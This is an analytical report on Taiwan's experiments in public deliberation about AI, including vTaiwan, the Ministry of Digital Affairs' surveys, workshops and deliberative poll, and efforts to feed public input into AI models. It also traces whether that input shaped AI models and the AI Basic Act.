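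vTaiwan's 80 per cent success rate also depends on which topics it accepts. It takes up a topic only after an agency has agreed to answer for it, so the rate covers only cases in which officials were already willing to listen. Madrid's online platform, Decide Madrid, lets any resident submit a proposal, and by Noveck's count only one of its 28,000 proposals became policy. vTaiwan has clearly influenced several laws and regulations, but its success rate does not measure how often the Taiwanese public gets what it asks for.

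### Criticisms of Polis and vTaiwan

Participants in vTaiwan are self-selected. Participedia expects them to be wealthier and better educated than the population, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the process favours people who are comfortable with technology. The usual reply is that vTaiwan isn't meant to be a sample of the public. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) defends its "voices in the room" approach, in which organisers make sure that each affected group takes part. This is a good way to find a workable proposal, because taxi drivers know things that a random sample would not, but it does not justify saying that "Taiwan" agreed. The consensus score doesn't make the result representative either, since it can balance only the groups that took part.

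The map of opinions also rests on incomplete data. Going by Moats and Tseng's totals, the average participant in the Uber debate cast about 27 votes, and 98 statements survived moderation, so most of the table of votes was filled in with averages. Small and colleagues call their correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They report that the two axes of the Uber map captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, so the map leaves out more than 70 per cent.

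Moats and Tseng question whether the two camps were real. The participants formed a spectrum with no clear gap in the middle, and many in the "anti-Uber" group liked its prices and flexible jobs. Dividing them into two groups may have hardened their positions, since the run of simple praise and criticism of Uber began shortly after the split appeared. Moats and Tseng say they cannot prove this. Their own map also leaves out disagreements, which could make the participants look less divided than they were. But the opening question invited a yes-or-no answer, and Small and colleagues themselves advise against such questions.

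Statements that everyone accepts may also be bland. One of the seven that emerged from the Uber debate was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, which hardly anyone could oppose. Another, that drivers should be free to join several fleets, was specific enough to put into a rule. Devine and colleagues found in their work on AI that people who agree on broad priorities can disagree about narrower decisions.

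A debate on Join, the government's petition platform, shows both the value and the limits of looking for consensus. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. They disagreed about caning but agreed on ways to prevent the crimes, such as alcohol locks in cars. A yes-or-no poll would have missed these practical ideas, but they didn't settle whether to cane offenders.

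vTaiwan's supporters most often complain that the government can ignore the results. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create vTaiwan, has called it "a tiger without teeth". C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned in 2018 that it could become "openwashing", a pretence of openness. Defenders can point out that agencies commit themselves at the start and often give reasons when they refuse. It would also be hard to justify binding an elected parliament to the views of a few hundred volunteers. A duty to respond within a fixed time would avoid that problem. vTaiwan's supporters sought something similar by backing a clause in a digital communications bill that would have created a legal framework for the government to respond to issues raised on such forums, but the bill failed to pass parliament in 2019.

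### Decline after 2017 and revival in 2023

vTaiwan's list of topics suggests that it was declining before 2019, although most accounts say it faded after that year. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 topics for 2015, four for 2016, seven for 2017, none for 2018, one each for 2019 and 2020, and none for 2021 or 2022. In 2018 Karen Yu, a legislator from the governing party, said that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the government and had come close to ending at times.

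Cui blames the loss of members, the pandemic and the government's preference for other forms of participation. vTaiwan's page for newcomers adds that many contributors went to work for the government and that the project lost its official counterparts. A draft of the book *Plurality*, which g0v volunteers discussed in their group chat (g0v, 2024), instead cites the effort required, the narrow range of topics and the fact that the government had no duty to respond.

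Some of these causes were signs of success. From 2017 every ministry had to appoint participation officers to work with the public, so the government was doing more of what the volunteers had done. Tang described Join as basically the same process as vTaiwan, with senior civil servants in place of g0v volunteers. By 2018 Join had nearly five million users and covered subjects well beyond digital policy, such as whether to build a hospital in the far south. An agency that agrees to take part in Join must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. vTaiwan had no comparable rule for its final proposals, and its volunteers had less reason to put in months of work when the government offered an easier route.

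The volunteers never fully disbanded and were still meeting weekly in 2020. In 2023 they joined the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, in a project on public input into AI. OpenAI chose the project as one of ten to receive $100,000 each, and vTaiwan became active again that July. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the project lacked the firm link to a decision that Taiwan's parliament had provided in earlier cases. Cui reports that some participants doubted whether AI developers would take their views seriously, and that the volunteers were still struggling to rebuild ties with the government.

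## What Taiwan's AI assemblies of 2023 and 2024 asked and found

The government started its own programme in 2023, while vTaiwan's volunteers were returning to work. In May the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) joined the alignment assemblies, a series of public deliberations on AI that the Collective Intelligence Project had just begun. MODA ran a survey and two workshops that summer and an online poll in March 2024. Over the same period, vTaiwan and its partners ran Recursive Public, which OpenAI funded. Only the 2024 poll used random invitations.

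### A survey and two workshops in 2023

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) commissioned a research centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei to run the first exercise, which grew out of a competition for ideas called the Ideathon. According to *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, MODA's Chinese draft of the results, the exercise was meant partly to decide how the next competition should treat entries made with generative AI. Its wider purpose was to find out what worried people about generative AI, so participants helped set an agenda and did not have to choose between policies.

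The survey used Polis. By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. That is an average of about 21 votes each, or 17 per cent of the 50,778 votes possible if everyone had voted on every statement. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people who vote early and never return cannot see statements added later. Polis sorted 260 people into opinion groups, and the other 143 had presumably cast too few votes to be included.

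| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources | 95% | not given | 145 |
| Civil servants need training before they use AI at work | 92% | not given | 166 |
| AI standards must consider many cultures, not one country's views | 88% | not given | 171 |
| Things that humans create mean more than things AI creates | 60% | 20% | 163 |
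| People exaggerate the dangers of new technology and need not understand it to use it | 55% | 34% | 185 |
| AI will bring an era without truth | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| The government's use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

The percentages are shares of the people who voted on each statement. The 95 per cent for labelling sources therefore represents about 138 people, a third of all participants. One statement, on AI as a tool, reached 100 per cent with only 27 voters. The English version of the results has two errors. It puts disagreement about the government's use of AI at 5 per cent, where the Chinese draft has 35, and it reverses the statement about human creations.

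Polis found three groups. One valued contact between people and expected AI to change parts of their lives, another was broadly neutral, and the third was more optimistic about AI tools. The groups agreed on a good deal, including that final judgements should remain with humans. The organisers summed up the majority view as positive towards generative AI but in favour of controls on some of its uses. In the Chinese draft, they limited this conclusion to survey respondents.

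The popular statements drew wide agreement partly because of their wording. Hardly anyone objects to training civil servants, and the statement on labelling sources leaves out who would pay for it and what would happen to a company that refused. The statement on cultures is the most relevant to Taiwan, where users often get answers based on text from elsewhere. But a person can want standards to take many cultures into account without having a view on which answer a model should give when two cultures conflict. None of the 22 statements that MODA published is about how a model should describe Taiwan.

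The survey led to workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in the southern city of Tainan on 2 September. Tang has said the ministry invited people who had raised good points online. The organisers describe most of the 95 participants as Ideathon entrants who volunteered, and the rest as invited experts and scholars.

The organisers chose six discussion topics, partly from the statements that had divided the survey's voters. The topics were the government's use of AI, regulation, identifying false information, open data, intellectual property, and AI's effects on education and thinking. Each topic had a table of about ten people, including two experts and two facilitators.

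The workshops opened with a short play. In one scene, an office worker with only a few hours uses AI to make an entry for an image competition, and a judge finds other people's work in it. Participants at each table then spent one round discussing the problems AI causes and a second discussing possible remedies.

In Taipei, participants asked whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. Most table groups wanted a way to trace AI content to its sources, though a few thought this unnecessary. Most also saw no need for separate competition classes for AI and human work, as long as entrants disclosed how they had used AI. Participants in Tainan favoured separate classes and a compulsory identifying code on finished works. Across the two cities, most participants wanted clear national rules, with the public having a say in the limits those rules set.

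The participants came from a narrow part of society. Men made up 61 per cent, about 87 per cent were under 50, and more than 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design. The organisers acknowledged this, as well as the fact that some participants did not fully understand the topic at their table. The organisers also said they could not guarantee any effect on policy. They claimed less convincingly in the same document that the participants "represent the people" and that their discussions can serve as "the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance".

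### Recursive Public and the question of local answers

Recursive Public asked what a model should do when cultures disagree, a question MODA's survey had left open. Its name refers to a plan to feed the results of each deliberation into the next. Devine and colleagues recruited 528 people for an international group, 327 for an international youth group and 212 for a Taiwanese group. All were volunteers, recruited through newsletters, social media, personal contacts and Chatham House's youth network. Just over half of the international group came from the United Kingdom, and about half worked in or around AI. The three groups add up to 1,067 people, but the organisers put the number who took part in the online discussions at a little over 700.

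The international group was asked what should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys AI, according to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024). Of the 389 statements participants produced, 307 (79 per cent) received at least 70 per cent agreement and 171 (44 per cent) received at least 90 per cent. For example, participants voted 77 to 3 for educating people about the benefits and biases of generative AI. They rejected a world authority for AI but supported a permanent international forum on its regulation.

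The youth and Taiwanese groups discussed the narrower question of how AI should handle topics where human rights meet local law or culture, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights. In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements (4 per cent) reached 70 per cent agreement and none reached 90 per cent. In the Taiwanese group, 43 of 75 statements (57 per cent) reached 70 per cent and two reached 90 per cent.

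These figures only partly support the conclusion of Devine and colleagues that broad agreement can break down over narrower decisions. Different people answered the broad and narrow questions, so differences between the respondents may explain some of the gap. The youth and Taiwanese groups discussed much the same question, yet their rates were 4 and 57 per cent, so something other than narrowness must also have mattered. The pattern is clearest for near-unanimous agreement, which 44 per cent of the broad statements reached, compared with almost none of the narrow ones.

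The youth group was also more united than "2 of 51" suggests. Of those who took a side, 79 per cent rejected the idea that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently in different countries. Some 72 per cent rejected the idea that it should follow a country's laws even where the country does not respect human rights. The count may include only statements that people agreed with, or treat passes as votes, and either method would hide shared opposition. But 58 per cent agreed that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions, so the group as a whole accepted some local variation, but not on basic rights.

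The organisers also tested whether a language model could summarise the results. Anthropic's Claude sorted 54 of the youth group's statements into three themes and reported a total of 925 agreements and disagreements. That total can hardly be right, because Devine and colleagues list 919 votes on just four of the statements, which would leave six for the other 50. They found "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and those of human analysts, and both described a divided group. But Claude's totals would have misled anyone who used them to measure support for each side.

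About 40 people attended a face-to-face meeting in Taiwan. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether a model's output is biased, but they argued over who should. Participants were also split on whether models should localise their answers at all. Most could accept a compromise in which users switch between outputs. A user in Taipei could then choose a Taiwanese answer about the country's national day, for instance. The compromise would not remove the disagreement, because a developer would still have to choose which answer users see first.

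Taiwan had a limited role in the report for OpenAI. Cui, the vTaiwan contributor, recalls that the report's data came from the English-language international discussion. The report does summarise the Taiwanese meeting, so Cui's point applies mainly to the computer analysis of the statements.

### The deliberative poll of March 2024

MODA next used deliberative polling, a method that aims to show what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced information. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then take the survey again. MODA commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the poll, and the university worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the discussion questions.

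The subject was information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of what people read and watch online. In a conversation with British consultants on archive.tw (2024), Tang said this choice came from a discussion held alongside the international Summit for Democracy in 2023. Delegates there had largely agreed to tackle information integrity first because they thought a society must be able to coordinate before it can deal with the other risks of AI.

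MODA sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, a number only the government uses, so recipients would know the message was genuine. Tang said about 170,000 arrived. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 1,760 people sent valid replies. The organisers chose participants from this group to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people took part in the online discussion, and 436 of them completed both surveys.

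They met in 44 groups of about ten, and 12 of the groups were for people who worked in digital fields. Software managed speaking time, prompted quieter members to talk and produced a live transcript, with no human facilitators. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and each group sent two questions to a panel of experts.

One topic was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms, such as Facebook, or supervision by the government. The others were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards. In the surveys, people rated proposals from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted 6 or more as support. The table gives some results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) report *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The "before" figures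 are calculated from the changes that MODA reports.

| Proposal (shortened) | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms that harm it through AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
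| The government should make platforms suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

MODA and Liu both highlight the 85 per cent of participants who supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. But 86.2 per cent gave primary responsibility to the government, so at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both statements, even though the organisers had asked which approach was better. Wanting both is reasonable, since a platform can police itself under the threat of a fine. However, a minister cannot tell from the poll which approach should prevail when they conflict.

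Most opinions changed only a little. Among the 16 policy proposals for which MODA gives the direction of change, support rose slightly for two and fell for 14, in all but one case by less than ten points. Support for many proposals had started near 90 per cent, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Participants also found the issues more complex than they had expected, and the organisers describe the participants' later answers as more cautious. MODA does not mention a control group that took both surveys without discussion, so some of the small changes may reflect people answering the same questions twice.

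The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is too large for that explanation. It is the clearest sign that the discussion changed people's minds, and it went against a common demand of transparency campaigners. MODA does not explain the fall. Participants may have come to think that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection, but the survey did not ask for reasons. MODA's announcement of the event, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, does not mention the change. It lists the outcomes as public involvement in AI regulation, better checking of doubtful content and platforms that people can trust.

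General attitudes to AI changed more than most of the policy opinions. The share who thought that AI had a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5 per cent, and the share who saw a negative effect rose by 18.8 points to 34.9 per cent. More people had evidently come to see both benefits and harms. Participants' average score on the knowledge questions rose by about half a question after the discussion. Trust in the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which had commissioned the event, rose by 9.2 points to 68.2 per cent. On 17 April MODA met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss related issues.

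### What volunteers and random invitations can show

In the conversation with the British consultants, Tang called the poll's participants "statistically representative" and suggested that this gave legislators confidence in the result. Tang has also said that the participants matched the population in gender, education, residence and occupation.

Random invitations make such a claim more plausible than it would be for the 2023 exercises. The Polis survey and Recursive Public mostly reached people who already followed the organisers or belonged to their networks. Texting random numbers also reaches people who have never heard of MODA or vTaiwan, because the organisers do not choose whom to ask.

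But people who receive a random invitation still decide whether to accept it. Only about 1 per cent of those who got MODA's message sent a valid reply. Suppose a tenth of the 170,000 recipients were AI enthusiasts, and 5 per cent of them replied, against 0.6 per cent of everyone else. The enthusiasts would have sent 850 replies and everyone else about 920, so enthusiasts would have made up nearly half of the pool. Balancing the pool by age, gender and residence would not have corrected this, because every age group and region contains enthusiasts and people who do not care.

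According to MODA's figures, 34.7 per cent of participants had a graduate degree, far above the share in the population, and only 11.7 per cent had no education beyond high school. Tang's claim that the group mirrored the population by education is therefore wrong. The organisers wanted 53.6 per cent of participants to be people who needed a computer or the internet for work, in line with the national figure, but 92.7 per cent were. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct for education. Nobody took part from Kinmen or Matsu, the Taiwanese islands closest to the Chinese coast.

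The organisers did not recruit all participants through the random messages. They planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals separately, through companies and online networks. Tang has said that the 450 people included more than 100 media practitioners. MODA counted 104 people in digital work, a broader category, who made up almost a quarter of those who completed both surveys.

This matters less when the majority is large. If support for fining platforms were 15 points lower among the public than in the poll, about 70 per cent would still favour fines. The poll is therefore good evidence that most Taiwanese people want stricter rules for platforms, though not that the share is exactly 85 per cent. But an error of six points could reverse the result on disclosing algorithms, where support ended at 55.6 per cent.

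A survey of volunteers can show that a concern exists and that people who disagree about other things share it, but not how common it is among the public. Tang told the consultants that Polis works best at the start of a discussion, when the range of opinion is too wide for organisers to map in advance. In 2023 participants could write their own statements, but in 2024 they rated proposals that the organisers had written, and three of the four topics were based on the assumption that platforms should use AI to protect information.

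The small groups did raise problems of their own in their questions to the experts. Some asked how the government could judge whether AI content was true without suppressing free speech. The survey proposal closest to this concern was to have an independent civic group oversee fact-checking, and 79.4 per cent supported it after the discussion.

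## Whether Taiwanese public input has changed any AI model

There is no known public record that traces an AI model's behaviour back to what Taiwanese people said in a deliberation. Audrey Tang has said several times that their views shaped TAIDE, the government-funded model, and an American experiment shows that such a change is possible. Claims of influence are easier to judge against four levels of evidence:

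1. The developer received the input, for example in a report or at a meeting.
2. The developer acknowledged it, by replying or by naming it in a publication.
3. The developer changed a decision because of it, such as a written rule or a budget.
4. The developer changed a model because of it, and outsiders can follow the path from the participants' words to the model's answers.

A transcript or a reply is enough to show contact between the public and a developer. Showing that the public changed a decision also requires some reason to think the developer would otherwise have decided differently. The best evidence that public input changed a model is a comparison with a version trained without that input.

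### Tang's advice to OpenAI

In spring 2023 Tang had a video call with Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleague Arka Dhar, who wanted to know whether a broader group of people could help decide AI policy. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with OpenAI*, Tang recommended using Polis to set the agenda and a randomly chosen group to reach a consensus. Tang also said OpenAI should promise in advance to respond to the most widely supported statements, perhaps the top ten, and warned that if it broke this promise, people would feel that it was "running a survey for show".

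That October, Tang told James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy, that the call "did eventually lead to the Democratic Input blog post", according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*. The post, published in May 2023, announced OpenAI's grant programme for experiments in public input. Tang's account has some support. At an event for the grant teams that September, a speaker from OpenAI credited a co-founder, evidently Zaremba, with championing the programme when it was only an idea, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023).

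But Zaremba had told Tang's colleague during the call that he had been reading about the subject for a few years and planned to build a prototype. Dhar had already tried Polis at OpenAI. OpenAI's later acknowledgements list Zaremba, Dhar and Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, but not Tang. The call may well have shaped the programme, but OpenAI was already interested. Tang was also giving a minister's advice on how to consult people, not passing on what the Taiwanese public wanted from AI.

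Tang made one request about the models themselves. Tang said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, supported only one of Taiwan's 20 national languages, Mandarin. Dhar offered to help, since OpenAI had already worked with Iceland to preserve its language. In October Tang complained to Hairston that OpenAI's models still answered in Cantonese while labelling it Taiwanese, and asked what had become of the work with Iceland. Hairston said that it was continuing, but that OpenAI did not yet know what to ask of its partners. OpenAI acknowledged the request but did not commit to a change.

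### The vTaiwan grant and OpenAI's later surveys

Recursive Public, the project by vTaiwan and Chatham House, was one of the ten OpenAI chose from nearly 1,000 applications. At the September event, the team presented its results, including the Taiwanese group's disagreement over whether ChatGPT should help a comedian write jokes about LGBTQ people. OpenAI therefore received Taiwanese views on a specific question about how a model should behave.

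The lessons OpenAI published were about how to run deliberations. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) named Recursive Public among the projects designed to find proposals with support across polarised groups. It also reported that people in the project's discussions were interested in using AI to improve democracy but wary of giving AI too much power. Neither lesson determines what ChatGPT should do for the comedian.

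Other teams found that opinions could change from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior". The programme appears to have influenced a decision about staff and research, but because ten teams were involved, vTaiwan's influence cannot be isolated.

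By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It published results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

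Researchers and a reasoning model turned these gaps into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. This is good evidence that public input changed a decision, because the company started from a measured disagreement and changed its rules. It is weaker evidence that a model changed, because OpenAI did not compare a model's answers before and after the new rules. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

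The survey also provides little evidence about Taiwan. Participants had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and Taiwan is not among the nine countries named in the main text. They gave individual rankings without discussing them, so the exercise was not a deliberation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, but it does not identify any rule or model that Taiwanese participants changed.

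### Anthropic's model trained on American views

Anthropic went further in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on a training method in which developers write a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft based on one of the principles, and revises it. Later, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developers use the revised answers and the choices as training data, so changing a principle can change the finished model.

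Tang described the experiment in *The people's AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy* (The Strategist, 2023). Researchers recruited 1,000 Americans chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis to vote on statements about issues such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a new model on it. By Tang's account, the new model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and less biased.

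Readers can therefore trace the public's input from the votes to the constitution to a trained model, and compare that model with a second one. The researchers still had to decide how to turn votes into principles, and the participants would not necessarily approve of a less biased model. In the conversation on archive.tw, Tang later told British consultants that the public's input had also reached Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, through a concern for disability rights that Anthropic's earlier constitution lacked.

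Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was a partner in the wider programme of alignment assemblies, but Americans cast the votes that shaped the constitution. The experiment is evidence that a developer can train a model on public input, but not that any developer has done so with Taiwanese input.

### Did the 2023 workshops change TAIDE?

In the same article, published in October 2023, Tang wrote that the results of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA)'s Polis survey would soon be open data, "facilitating the training of AI language models aligned with Taiwan's distinct experiences". The ministry had promised in September to use the two workshops to adjust the language model. According to MODA, the head of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which runs TAIDE, attended the Tainan workshop and called citizens stakeholders in AI.

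Tang has since said the promise was kept. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang said the government was using transcripts of the workshop videos "to constitutionally align TAIDE", and agreed that this meant Anthropic's method. In 2024, Tang told the British consultants that the workshops had produced a constitutional document and that developers had built reward models, which score a model's answers during training, to bring out Taiwanese cultural concerns. On another occasion, Tang said the workshops had provided "some constitutional guidelines" for the science minister's language model.

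The claim that the workshops influenced TAIDE is plausible but undocumented. These accounts all come from Tang. They are consistent and describe a method that works, and Tang was well placed to know what MODA had passed on, though another part of the government was training the model. There is no known published constitution for TAIDE, no known list matching its principles to what participants said, and no known comparison with a version trained without those principles.

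Official accounts of TAIDE are little help here because they mainly concern the text that the model learned from, while a constitution would affect a later stage of training. NCHC, the national computing centre that helped to build TAIDE, says that it provided the computing environment and that another research centre collected and screened the training data. The *調查報告* (investigation report) of the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other public bodies, criticised the lack of systematic planning in collecting the training text and found that the project team had been left to collect it alone.

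The Polis survey's short statements would come to a few thousand tokens, too few to matter in pretraining. They could have more effect as principles for training. For example, TAIDE's developers could turn the near-unanimous support for labelling the sources of AI-generated content into a rule to prefer answers that name their sources. They could then train one version with the rule and one without, and count how often each named a source.

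Many of the workshops' other conclusions would be harder to use. Competition organisers would have to decide whether AI images should have their own class, and a call for clear national rules gives almost no guidance on how a chatbot should answer. The participants also disagreed. Tang said that people in Taipei and Tainan had "very different expectations" of AI's role in the community. To train one model for both groups, somebody would have had to choose between those expectations or find a compromise, and no published account explains who did so.

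According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the AI Objectives Institute used the 2023 open data to make an interactive visual report. No other use of the data outside the ministry is documented, including in any AI model.

In a later account, Tang called TAIDE "collectively tuned by the Taiwanese people" and said that the government had used it to combine the proposals from all 44 groups in the March 2024 poll. In 2024, however, Tang told the British consultants that officials had used the poll in drafting their law through "old-fashioned reading" of the discussion platform's output. Both statements could be true if they refer to different tasks. But using TAIDE to summarise a deliberation would not show that an earlier deliberation had changed the model.

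### The March 2024 poll and the AI evaluation centre

Public input could also influence models indirectly, through the tests that developers try to pass. MODA set up an AI Evaluation Center in late 2023 to test language models and, later, other kinds of AI. In October 2023, Tang had told Hairston that alignment assemblies would "crowdsource those evaluations". In April 2024, Tang met with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, presented the results of the March poll, and invited the companies to submit models for testing.

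The centre's criteria did not come from the poll. According to its *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had combined criteria from the American standards agency NIST, the international standards body ISO and the EU, and added some from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit MITRE. Tang called the accuracy criterion "somewhat domestic" because it included a test of Taiwanese vocabulary. For example, a model asked to translate "potato" should answer 馬鈴薯, the Taiwanese word, and not 土豆, the usual word on the mainland. But the idea of translation tests was about a year older than the poll, since Tang had told Zaremba in spring 2023 that a government institute was already working on them.

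Tang wanted the assemblies to define terms that a computer could not test automatically, such as "integrity". Tang told the British consultants that an assembly was like an "instant jury" that could decide what the abstract words in international guidelines meant in practice. Tang gave neither audience an example of a criterion that the centre had added or reworded because of the poll. The centre still had to specify its test items later in 2024, so the poll might have affected them after the meeting, but there is no known record that it did.

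The poll did give the ministry a reason to propose a different kind of test. Participants wanted large platforms evaluated on how well they identify deceptive AI content, and Tang told the companies that the centre or the responsible authority should develop standards for this. Such a test would apply to Facebook's detection system, for example, rather than to a chatbot's answers.

Tang also put three of the participants' demands to the companies: label AI interactions and cite sources, suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and mark AI-generated images and video. The companies answered mostly with measures already under way. Google described a YouTube labelling tool it had announced the previous December. OpenAI said it had added information about origin to its generated images, and Microsoft later replied in writing, citing principles it had adopted in 2018. The companies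 acknowledged the poll in these replies, but it cannot have led to any policy they had announced before it took place.

The request for testing got a more mixed response. Teddy Lee of OpenAI's Collective Alignment team suggested that the centre could have access similar to that of the company's outside researchers. Max Chen of Meta was happy to receive test reports on its open-weight models and offered to show the centre's standards to the teams developing its chatbot. Google's representative preferred to publish documentation about its models, but agreed to take the request to colleagues after Tang explained that the centre did not need the weights. Microsoft left the question to OpenAI, whose models it licensed.

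Tang concluded that there were "essentially two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. That was a generous reading, because Lee still had to consult colleagues and Chen did not promise to delay a product if it failed the tests. Tang also suggested that Meta could use TAIDE's alignment materials to adapt its larger models for Taiwan, but Chen did not take up the offer during the meeting.

In an August 2025 talk recorded in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), Divya Siddarth, who leads the Collective Intelligence Project, said the organization had worked with companies to build public input "directly into models". She mentioned Taiwan separately, as one of the governments it had worked with on evaluations and democratic processes.

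### Doubts about being heard and the value of pilots

Some Recursive Public participants doubted that AI developers would listen to them, and outsiders shared those doubts. VentureBeat ran an article titled *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* Tang pressed Hairston to ensure that the grants led to more than "just a consultation", and wanted communities to be able to use the results to align models themselves.

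There is still a good case for running such pilots. Developers cannot use public input well until they know how to recruit participants, handle disagreement and turn opinions into rules. The grant teams tested ways to do each, and OpenAI published their code. The teams also found practical problems, such as speech recognition software that struggled with Filipino languages. A developer that learned this in a pilot could avoid excluding those speakers from a decision that mattered.

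Taking part can also change participants' views. Two of the grant teams found that people who discussed an AI policy question became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. If this leads them to demand a say from companies and legislators, a pilot may have an effect that would not show up in a comparison of models.

But the same finding is a reason for caution, because an organiser who makes people more hopeful about their influence without giving them any has misled them. This is a bigger problem when organisers promise that the discussions will adjust a model, as MODA did in 2023, than when they describe the exercise as research. Following Tang's advice to Zaremba, a developer could commit in advance to answering the most widely supported proposals one by one and publish its reasons for each one it rejected. Participants could then see whether the developer had considered what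 they said, even if the model stayed the same.

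## Whether public deliberation has shaped Taiwan's AI laws

A law's origins are easier to trace than those of a model's answers, because drafts, bills and votes have dates. In a talk on the Ministry of Digital Affairs' website, Tang called the alignment assemblies "pivotal in shaping AI policy and risk assessment". Two laws can be used to check that claim. The AI Basic Act sets principles for the whole government. A 2024 anti-fraud law puts duties on online advertising platforms, and Tang often presents it as the result of that year's deliberative poll.

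### How the AI Basic Act became law

Legislators were proposing AI laws well before Taiwan's first assembly. In a 2026 article on the Act and intellectual property, Chang Chung-hsin dates the first bill to May 2019. Its lead sponsor was Jason Hsu, who had helped create vTaiwan. The Taiwan People's Party introduced its own bill in September 2022, and a legislative committee held a hearing on AI and other digital subjects that December.

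In 2023 the cabinet set up a task force on digital law. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), the task force decided that guidelines should come before laws, and rules for particular fields before general ones. It also wanted the government to regulate its own use of AI before regulating companies.

That November, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) announced that it would introduce a basic act, according to Chuang and Ke in *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?* In Taiwan, a basic act sets out principles for a field and directs the government to bring its other laws into line with them. The NSTC consulted industry, academics and other agencies, and published a draft of 18 articles on 15 July 2024.

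Progress then slowed. DIGITIMES reported that in November 2024 the legislature had three or four rival versions of the bill and was waiting for the cabinet's. MODA took over the bill in 2025, and legislators held hearings and review meetings from April. The cabinet approved its bill on 28 August. The legislature passed the Act on 23 December, and it took effect on 14 January 2026.

In one late dispute, the two opposition parties voted to name the NSTC as the law's lead authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). President Lai's party objected that basic acts traditionally do not name one, but it was in the minority. The NSTC therefore leads on a law that MODA had steered through the legislature.

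### What the Act requires

Article 4 of the Act lists seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI. They have the same names as the principles in the 2024 draft. *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), a note by the law firm K&L Gates, identifies the foreign document that each principle draws on.

| Principle | What it covers in the Act | Foreign document behind the 2024 draft |
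|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Social fairness, the environment, and training to narrow the digital divide | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| Human autonomy | Basic rights, cultural values and human oversight | OECD recommendation on AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Minimal use of personal data, and reuse of data that is not sensitive | US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
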